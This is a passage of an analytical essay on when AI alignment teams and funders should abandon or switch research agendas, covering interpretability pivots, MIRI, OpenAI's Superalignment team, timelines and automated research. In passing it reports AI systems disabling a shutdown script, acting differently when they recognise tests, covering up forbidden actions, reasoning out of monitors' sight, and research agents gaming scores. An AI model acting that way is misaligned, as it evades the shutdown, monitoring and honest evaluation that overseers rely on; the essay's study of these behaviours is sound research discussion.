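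| Extracting a goal that researchers had hidden in a model | Usefully |

Autoencoders did well when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said that autoencoders did worse than much simpler tools when researchers already had a concept in mind. Someone who knows the concept can collect examples of it and train a small classifier directly, without breaking the rest of the model's activity into parts. The team decided that autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

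It also had broader reasons for giving up complete reverse engineering. Some of a model's components compensate when researchers switch others off, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models had begun to act over many steps and use tools, which made their computations far more complicated. They had also started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming or gaming their tests, that earlier models hardly displayed.

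The team now starts most projects from a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy is to suppress the same behaviour in a current model. A proxy is good if success at it would convince the team that it was closer to the goal. Even a good proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognises only open admissions of lying would score well on an easy test but miss a careful liar. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether the work has produced something it can test. If it hasn't, they change their approach, switch projects, or consciously decide to continue.

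These checks serve much the same purpose as the milestones described earlier. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had used such checks from the start. Two weeks is a sensible period for a project that needs a few quick experiments, but a poor deadline for a whole agenda. The team accepts that slower work, such as developing new kinds of network, needs longer.

The example it uses most is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests the model misbehaved 0% of the time, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity on one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. The difference between the two is called a steering vector:

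v = a(test) − a(real user).

Subtracting a multiple of the direction v while the model worked made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Researchers had spent years on autoencoders partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for tasks like this, but a simpler method using two prompts and a subtraction worked at least as well.

The result should be interpreted cautiously because the vector might carry other concepts that cause misbehaviour directly. Google DeepMind does not think that happened, but considers it important to check. One well-chosen success also cannot establish how useful a whole agenda is, and the team says its view rests on many projects rather than this one. Still, the example is evidence against the claim that researchers must understand a model deeply before they can do anything useful with its internals.

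The team did not ask everyone to follow. It called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and said it could not rule out success with more time and investment. Its members disagreed about how much basic science to do, but agreed that some fraction of the field should ideally pursue it. They thought the next researcher to choose a project would probably do more good with a pragmatic one, but admitted that they could not easily tell whether ambitious work was overcrowded.

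### The case for continuing

Within a week of the announcement, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious interpretability work was still making progress. Gao was speaking personally, not for OpenAI.

The example comes from the study of circuits, the parts of a network that together produce one behaviour. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, which makes over 1,500 in total, and the account left out a large part of the network. By late 2025 Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained new models with very few connections to do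 this, so the comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Gao expects that researchers can extend the method to existing models, but they had not yet shown this.

Gao's group also tested circuits more strictly. They replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value and checked that the behaviour remained. Earlier work had averaged over texts resembling the task, but Gao's group averaged over the whole range of training text, which removes more of the help a circuit might be getting from the rest of the network. Even stricter tests exist, but every current method scores zero on the strictest. Gao saw this as a sign that the field had good measures left to improve on, though it also shows how far the field was from its goal.

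Gao gave two reasons for wanting full understanding even though partial understanding is already useful. Full understanding could distinguish between explanations that fit the same outward behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming or merely confused. It might also carry over to future systems, because a developer who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes will break it, whereas a fix found by trial and error may fail without warning.

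Some readers of Gao's post doubted that anyone could reach the goal. They argued that to answer any question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it, and so would need to know it in almost full detail. If the aim is only a more reliable answer, the difference between ambitious and pragmatic work is no longer obvious. Another reader defended the ambitious agenda by pointing to a limit on pragmatic methods. Developers who train against a signal of bad behaviour may teach the model to hide the signal, while deeper understanding could let them correct the cause. On this view, an agenda is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, even if its present results are very limited.

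Google DeepMind and Gao disagree mainly about what should count as progress, and less about the facts. Gao's measures test whether an explanation is correct, while Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, like all other work. A perfect explanation of a tiny model would do well on Gao's measures but might not help with any task. If the benefits of understanding grow gradually, Google DeepMind's standard is fair, and poor results on tasks are a real warning. If most of the benefit comes only when an explanation is nearly complete, poor results are little evidence of failure. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports the gradual view for ordinary misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about a model that deliberately hides its aims, which was the danger that complete reverse engineering was meant to address.

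One alignment researcher also criticized the pivot for choosing work by its expected impact within ten years, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and nobody can predict their uses. The critic's example was Newton, who could hardly have planned the uses of mechanics. The critic also feared that much of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment and settled for small improvements. Others replied that small improvements produce most of the world's progress and can greatly reduce risk. The Newton example also leaves out people who followed their curiosity and discovered nothing.

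A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked the team for pivoting openly and said the outcome had been foreseeable for years. The critic thought the agenda had dominated for so long partly because the community revered its founder. That is a reason to be wary of how agendas become favourites. But the critic's early prediction might have been right for the wrong reasons, and the evidence on autoencoders did not exist when the agenda began.

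### Anthropic's shift a year later

Anthropic had been the centre of the ambitious agenda. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the interpretability team had long focused on breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact, but had changed its priorities substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

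One reason was that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Most of the others concern growing demand for the team's help. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, people need to know what the model was "thinking", and its internal activity may be the only record.

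The pragmatic agenda had become more valuable, and the ambitious one also looked harder than before. A team can have good reason to switch even if its old agenda is as promising as ever, so outsiders should not count every departure as a failure of that agenda.

Better tools were another attraction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. A description that loses information leads to a worse reconstruction, so training rewards informative ones. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked these findings with other methods.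 According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on its products that are based on tools that turn activity into text, though they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

These tools are an obvious target for a 2026 critique that calls pragmatic interpretability a trap. It argues that researchers take on the extra work of studying a model's internals but must compete on results with people who do not. Work that teaches something without beating a simpler method then disappears, and a project that began as science becomes engineering at a disadvantage. A natural language autoencoder may fail as both science and engineering, because nobody can trace which part of the model's activity produced which words, and the describing model may report thoughts that were never there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards faithful explanations.

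The critique is right that a better score is not the same as better understanding, and that a manager under pressure will find the score easier to defend. Its argument that researchers must choose between them is less convincing. A proxy task can test understanding, for example when one group hides a goal in a model and another tries to find it. Lindsey's group also works more freely than Google DeepMind recommends, following its curiosity and using objective tests mostly to confirm what it has found. If Google DeepMind is right that this group has been unusually successful, a pragmatic team can leave room for science, although it may need very good researchers to do so.

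Anthropic has also continued its longer-term work on the basic science of how models think and generalise. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson took up the original hope of reading a network like a computer program. They searched a single-layer model for connections that do nothing useful and exist only because concepts share limited space. If researchers could identify and remove those connections, the remaining network might be much simpler to read. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Something like a skeleton team therefore remains, and it still produces research.

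### An early case for returning

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on early image models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had stopped focusing on single neurons because of a mistake. He wrote that the best-known evidence for superposition was a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it back out, and that he never saw another such circuit.

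The old image model also had design faults that made its last layer unreadable. When Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data with more modern components, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of language model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activity is counted separately, and that most of the rest have two related jobs. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary, and the percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job.

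Other researchers have tested parts of the claim. The results support it in some respects, but they also show how much work remains.

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each step in one model's selected components. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.
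- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output rather than only at what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

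Even if each neuron is readable, a network may remain too large to follow if a single prediction involves more and more neurons. Researchers also do not know whether the results hold for companies' unpublished designs. On practical tasks, the neurons did about as well as the history of autoencoders would suggest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples.

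Even so, the episode bears on how much a funder should have concluded from the autoencoder results. Autoencoders were one method within the ambitious agenda. Suppose agenda A has a 60% chance of being sound when its main method fails, and that the method could never have worked if A were unsound. If it had a 40% chance of working on a sound agenda, the failure lowers A to

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 47%.

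If the method had a 90% chance of working on a sound agenda, its failure lowers the probability that agenda A is sound to 13%. A team that needs six months to retrain for B should leave A once that probability falls to about 37%, which happens only if the failed method had at least a 61% chance of working on a sound agenda. For interpretability, that chance is a matter of judgement, but the field had put so much into autoencoders that people could easily have mistaken the end of the method for the end of the agenda.

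Cammarata's essay is also a small example of unwritten knowledge. Readers of the 2019 work could not tell from its one striking circuit that its discoverers had never found another, and it took one of those discoverers to go back and ask what the circuit had really shown.

Demand for such people has already risen. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These talks suggest that a company returning to the agenda may have to pay more than its former teams cost, as technology companies did with neural networks in 2013, though they are not evidence that the theory is right.

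### How costly were the interpretability pivots?

Neither company has published what it lost by changing direction, but much of what the researchers knew seems to have remained useful. Google DeepMind's examples are experience in working with a model's internals, investigating strange behaviour in depth, and designing experiments that can separate competing explanations. The Sonnet 4.5 work needed experience with model internals, although it produced little new understanding of the model.

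Sometimes the researchers needed no specialised tools. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro would disable a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems took priority over the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The useful skill was an interpretability researcher's habit of looking for other explanations, which carried over to the new agenda without extra effort.

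The people who made the pivot are the ones reporting that it succeeded, so they may understate what they lost. They also moved to a similar agenda, keeping their employer, their computers and most of their colleagues, and went on studying language models. They probably needed less than six months of preparation, so hysteresis gave them little reason to stay. In the running example, a team should leave A after five dry years if switching takes six months of preparation, but after two if it takes none.

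The bigger loss may be in skills that only the old agenda uses, such as training autoencoders at very large scale, but it will show only if the teams return to that agenda. Other groups, including Goodfire, Gao's colleagues and part of Anthropic itself, are maintaining those skills for now, so each company's decision was safer than if everyone had left at once.

### MIRI gave up on its own ideas

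MIRI was the best-known centre of theoretical alignment research. In 2017 it began new research directions that combined theory with software engineering. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of the results private by default, partly for fear that they would speed up AI development. In December 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. Its senior researchers had too little hope in the approach to continue. Some staff left, and the rest looked for a better approach.

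The institute did not stop for lack of money, since Coefficient Giving had granted it $7.7 million earlier that year. The decision was unusually strong evidence against the approach because it came from the people who understood it best and had the most reason to defend it. But outsiders could not examine that evidence because so little was public. Anyone who wanted to revive the work, or just avoid repeating it, would have to find the former staff and ask them. A funder of private research could reduce this problem by requiring a sealed account of what failed, which the team could release once the danger had passed.

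MIRI's older work on the foundations of agency continued for a time. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy first, public communication second and research third. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before developers built dangerously capable systems, and it wanted governments to agree on a halt. The agent foundations researchers left later that year, and some continued working independently.

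The two decisions have different implications for other funders. In 2020 MIRI judged that a particular approach did not work. In 2024 it judged that alignment research as a whole would take too long, which is compatible with agent foundations being sound. A funder who expects more time than MIRI does, or who thinks a halt might succeed and provide it, could reasonably support the same researchers even after the second decision.

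MIRI was also much less able to reuse its staff's skills in its second switch than Google DeepMind was in its own. Proving theorems about agents does little to prepare people to persuade legislators, so the institute recruited others for its new work. It kept its name, its leaders and its view of the danger, but hardly any of the team that had pursued the old agenda.

### OpenAI lost a team, not an argument

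OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, with the help of AI systems that would do alignment research. It also promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that July.

The team had little time to test its ideas. In December 2023 it published its best-known result, on weak-to-strong generalization. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, far better than the model that supplied the answers. This was a limited success in a setting that only resembles people supervising a more intelligent machine, but it was not a reason to stop. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned.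 OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into its planned four years, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Former staff told journalists that the team had never received its promised share of computing power.

If an agenda ends because its leaders quarrel with their employer, a funder should hardly change their estimate of how likely it is to be sound. In the running example, the estimate for A would stay at about 60%. OpenAI's managers might have withheld computing power because they privately doubted the research, which would be some evidence against it. But they would have had much the same incentive if they needed the computing power for products.

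Work on the agenda continued elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to work on many of the same problems, and a few researchers were still working on weak-to-strong generalization in 2025. Some work continued even inside OpenAI, where Gao and other former members of the team published a large study of sparse autoencoders in June 2024, after the team had disbanded. Gao was still pursuing ambitious interpretability there 18 months later.

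OpenAI's broken promise may do more lasting harm. Researchers who join a four-year program because of a public commitment, and see the program end within a year, have good reason to ask their next employer for something firmer than an announcement. A philanthropic funder could have taken over the team's salaries in May 2024, but it could not have supplied a fifth of OpenAI's computers or given the researchers access to the company's unreleased models.

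## How do short timelines and automated research change the answer?

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years. Every alignment team has a deadline of some kind, because a method for making an AI system safe is much less useful once developers have built and released that system, but nobody knows when that deadline will come. Timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, changed a lot in 2026.

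A deadline makes exploring less worthwhile. The earlier long shot yields nothing in its first year, then has a 30% chance of yielding 1 unit a year from then on, while a safe agenda yields 0.7 a year. Trying the long shot means giving up 0.7 units in the first year. If the funder can return to the safe agenda without loss, each later year gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 units on average. Without discounting, the trial yields slightly more on average than staying with the safe agenda if nine years are left, and less if eight are left.

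Time lost to switching agendas also matters more when the deadline is near. A year of retraining uses up a tenth of the time if ten years remain, and half if only two do.

### Three dry years on A

Suppose the team in the running example has had three years on agenda A without a breakthrough. The chance that A is sound has fallen to 43.4%, B is still at 50%, and a switch takes a year of preparation. With T years left, the chances of a breakthrough are

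staying on A: 0.434 × (1 − 0.8^T)

switching to B for good: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^(T−1)).

| Years left | Stay on A | Switch now for good | Stay for a while, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 24.4% | 25.1% |
| 5 | 29.2% | 29.5% | 31.0% |
| 10 | 38.8% | 43.3% | 50.6% |

With four years left, B's better odds don't make up for the year lost to switching, so the team should stay on A throughout. With five years left, staying and switching are about equally good. With ten, switching is clearly better, because no amount of work on A can raise the chance of success above 43.4%.

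The last column shows the best plan that delays the switch. With ten years left, the team should give A four more years and then move. By then it will have spent seven years on A without results, which is also when it would leave if there were no deadline. A distant deadline therefore changes very little, but when the deadline is near, the team should stay with A even if another agenda looks better.

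### Forecasts in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that speed-up at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now think AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather have AI alone than the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, if nobody deliberately slows development.

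Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving themselves quickly. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary of Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

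These forecasts lead to different decisions in the running example. Suppose, crudely, that the deadline is either two years away, at the end of 2028, or fourteen years away, in 2040. If the early date has a 20% chance, switching to B now succeeds 39.8% of the time and staying on A succeeds 36.3% of the time. The two plans tie when the early date is about 50% likely, and above that staying is more likely to succeed. At 50%, the average deadline is eight years away, and a team that planned for that average would switch.

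The team does better still by staying for two years and moving to B only if the early date has passed. That plan succeeds 46.5% of the time if the early date has a 20% chance, and 34.9% if it has a 50% chance, so both Erdil and Kokotajlo should prefer it to the other two plans. It also protects the team against forecasts that change quickly, since a team that began a year of retraining because of one forecast could easily face a very different one before it finished.

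### Which dates should a funder plan for?

A slow agenda is useful only if transformative AI arrives late enough for the work to have an effect. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this reduces the value of slow work less than it seems to. His example is a book that needs five years to have an effect. At the time, he thought transformative AI had about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book kept 80% of its value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. His examples of slow work include founding a research field and training students.

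The discount depends heavily on the forecast. Ord's median date was 2038, but on Lifland's figures, a five-year project would have a 35–65% chance of being overtaken within little more than a year.

Even with an agreed forecast, a funder may not want to weight each date by its probability alone. *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, proposes asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and how much difference one's own work could make at each date. It takes rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and assumes that the same effort achieves three times as much if it is aimed at the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and methods matter.

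| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

According to the post, the multipliers may be totally wrong. If the first were 1.5 instead of 3, the weight on the years before 2029 would fall from 44% to 28%. Even the original figures put 56% of the weight on later years, so an agenda that can't deliver anything before 2029 would have to be about 1.8 times as useful afterwards to match one that helps throughout. That is demanding, but a good slow agenda might manage it.

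The answer may also depend on whether one is contributing research or money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research is automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because power would be less likely to end up in very few hands. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in the 2027 scenario. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start at once plausibly could. Funders probably could not, because it takes time to turn money into trained people and working organisations.

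A researcher and their funder could therefore reasonably plan for different dates. Pessimism about early dates can also be a reason to plan for later ones. *What timelines to act on* suggests that someone who thinks an early arrival of advanced AI would almost certainly end badly might have more impact by investing in the worlds where success is possible.

These weights leave out one advantage of work aimed at early deadlines. If the deadline turns out to be late, the people who did that work can move on to other problems, whereas a theory that needs eight more years is no use if the deadline is 2028. The 18-month horizon that Anthropic's interpretability team now uses for most of its work follows the same logic.

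### Work that more people can't speed up

The running example counts effort in team-years, so it treats one team working for ten years as equal to ten teams working for one year. Where that is true, a funder with enough money can respond to short timelines by hiring more teams, without making anyone switch agendas.

Some theorists think much of alignment research can't be sped up by adding people. One offers a toy model in which solving the problem takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away and something brings it forward by two years, the project fails because the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if the same change completes all 900 years of divisible work. On this view, experiments on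 existing models are mostly divisible, but finding the right concepts is not, because each new idea depends on somebody having absorbed the last one.

The same theorist observes that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start new directions instead of speeding up existing ones. If every direction takes 30 years, starting more of them doesn't get any of them finished sooner. Others reply that directions differ in how long they take, so starting more of them improves the odds that one will be short.

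The 25-year figure is invented, and the examples behind it come mainly from mathematics and physics. But if the indivisible work really does take that long, it will finish too late under nearly all of the forecasts above, even with more money for theory. The case for funding it therefore depends on a long pause in AI development, on the work taking less time than it seems to, or on AI systems that can do the thinking faster.

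The last of these is no longer far-fetched. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely, whereas the toy model's slow pieces are slow largely because nobody yet knows what questions to ask.

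### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most direct test so far of AI systems as alignment researchers. It tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), giving in to jailbreaks, seeking power and revealing private information.

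For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and posted the score for the other four to read. A separate AI monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

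(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. With two tests, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, while closing half of each scores 50%. A method that left any test unimproved scored zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

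The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

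The comparison favored the agents, who could see their scores and try again. Their result for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw how it did, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a second experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, they started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

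Price matters as much as quality here. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents cost $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the processors, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

### Cheaper restarts and cheaper tests

If agents can learn a subject from its literature in hours, several of the costs described earlier should shrink. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project, gives some idea of how much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents spend a combined 800 hours on weak-to-strong generalization, one of Superalignment's old subjects. The agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, which would pay the team of five in the running example for a little over four days.

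But Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment, was one of the people behind the project. The agents did the work, and someone who already knew the agenda helped define the problem and decide what would count as success. The agents might be much less useful to a funder who revived an agenda after everyone who knew it had left.

The running example shows what faster preparation would be worth. After three dry years on A, switching to B for good beats staying only if enough time remains:

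| Preparation needed | Switching wins if more than this remains |
|---|---|
| Two years | 7.5 years |
| One year | 4.8 years |
| Six months | 2.9 years |
| One month | 7 months |

Short timelines make teams more reluctant to switch, and automation can cancel that effect if it shortens preparation enough.

Automated research also weakens the case for skeleton teams. In the earlier example, a skeleton team broke even at a 10% yearly chance of wanting the agenda back, assuming a restart would take 10 team-years, including the delay. If agents cut the restart to 2 team-years, the break-even chance rises to 50%. But if one person who could direct the agents were enough to preserve the agenda, that would take a fifth of the skeleton team's effort, and the break-even chance would return to 10%.

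Written records may become more valuable for the same reason. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' literature survey, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the shared forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. These were single runs, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Still, an agent could find an archive of failed experiments quite useful, even one too long for a human newcomer to read.

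Faster research also lets funders learn sooner whether an agenda is sound. If agents raised a sound agenda's chance of a breakthrough from 20% to 50% a year, one year without a breakthrough would lower the chance that A is sound from 60% to 43%. At the old rate, the same drop took three years. For some agendas, automation could therefore provide the cheap tests that Nelson's case for parallel work depended on.

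### A system that divides its own effort

Once agents can run many trials, they have to divide effort among research plans, much as a funder divides it among agendas, but on a smaller scale. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides which research plans deserve more work. One part drafts plans and keeps them in a tree, where each new plan branches off from the one it modifies. Another part carries out the chosen plan and reports a score. Both draw on the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, so more planning leaves fewer tokens for experiments.

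The system chooses among branches it has already tested with probabilities proportional to

Q^α, where α = 1/r, up to a maximum of 10.

Q is the branch's average score so far and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. If one branch has scored 0.6 and another 0.5, the system would pick the higher-scoring one 55% of the time at the start, 59% with half the budget left, and 86% with a tenth left. It explores less as the budget runs out because there will be fewer chances to use what it learns.

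On 12 tasks that required rediscovering known results in AI research, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher on average than AutoResearch, a system that keeps refining a single line of work. It made 50.6% fewer attempts with the same token budget. Excluding one task reduces the lead to 3.7%. In a separate six-task test, adjusting α to the remaining budget scored 0.537 on average, compared with 0.507 for the best fixed value. Each version ran only two or three times per task, so this is modest support for the rule.

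Alignment funders can't copy the rule directly, because PrimeScientist loses almost nothing by changing direction. A stored plan is just as good after twenty other experiments, whereas researchers may leave an agenda while it is paused. PrimeScientist's tasks also come with a score it can use to judge how promising each branch is. A funder comparing debate with the theory of agency has no such score.

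### The pull towards what can be measured

That difference could distort the field. Agents improve fastest where a computer can check the result, so agendas with good tests will produce more papers and visible progress whether or not they are more likely to be sound. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. If a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it appears only in more capable models, their agents have no score to improve. Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only when a model works for days, which makes each trial slow however many agents are available.

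The agents' scores need to be checked for cheating. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the reported methods came from these cases, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Automated research agents also tend to choose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. This did no visible harm on tests with clear scores. But if the field relied on such agents to choose its agendas, many teams might end up pursuing only a few independent ideas. AI models have also so far been poor judges of which safety proposals are promising.

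Speeding up a measurable agenda with agents can reduce the share of effort it should get. In the running example, the best division of ten team-years was six on A and four on B. If agents double the productivity of work on A and do nothing for B, the best division becomes five and five. If they quadruple it, A should get only four. This is because work on A reaches diminishing returns sooner, while its 40% chance of being unsound doesn't change. With only two team-years to spend, both should still go to A. A funder who expects several more years can therefore treat automation as a reason to move people towards the questions that agents can't yet score.

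## Should each funder and lab diversify, or only the field as a whole?

In most of the calculations so far, one decision-maker controls all the effort. In practice, dozens of funders and companies each control part of it, so the field can cover several agendas even if each funder or company supports only one.

Suppose other funders already pay for nine team-years on A and none on B. A tenth team-year on A would raise the field's chance of a breakthrough by 1.6 percentage points. The same team-year on B would raise it by 4.8 points, even though B is less likely to be sound. A small funder should therefore put its whole budget into B, up to eight team-years. A ninth would add more on A. Even a team that had trained on A and was half as productive on B would add 2.4 points on B, more than it would by staying on A.

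This advice assumes that the funder knows what the others are doing, and that the others won't change their plans in response. But a large funder might be steering the whole field towards the best division. If so, when a small funder supports a team-year on B, the large funder can move one of its own from B to A. The small funder would do more good by funding work that the large one can't or won't support.

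### When everybody fills the same gap

Suppose ten funders have one team-year each and all accept the odds in the running example. If each backs the favourite, all ten team-years go to A. If each expects the others to do that and backs B to compensate, all ten go to B, which is worse.

| How the ten funders choose | Team-years on A and B | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each backs the favourite | 10 and 0 | 53.6% |
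| Each tries to fill the gap | 0 and 10 | 44.6% |
| Each tosses a coin | Varies | 59.3% |
| Each picks A with a 60% chance | Varies | 59.7% |
| One after another, seeing earlier choices | 6 and 4 | 60.7% |

Choosing at random does almost as well as full coordination, because it stops the funders from all reacting in the same way. But it works only when the agendas have similar chances of being sound. If B had a 20% chance of being sound, tossing coins would lower the chance of a breakthrough to 47.2%, well below the chance if all the funders backed A.

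### How rivalry can spread researchers out

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They all agree that one of two methods is more likely to work, so they all use it. If it fails, nobody has tried the other. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but someone who could assign their work would have divided them between the two methods.

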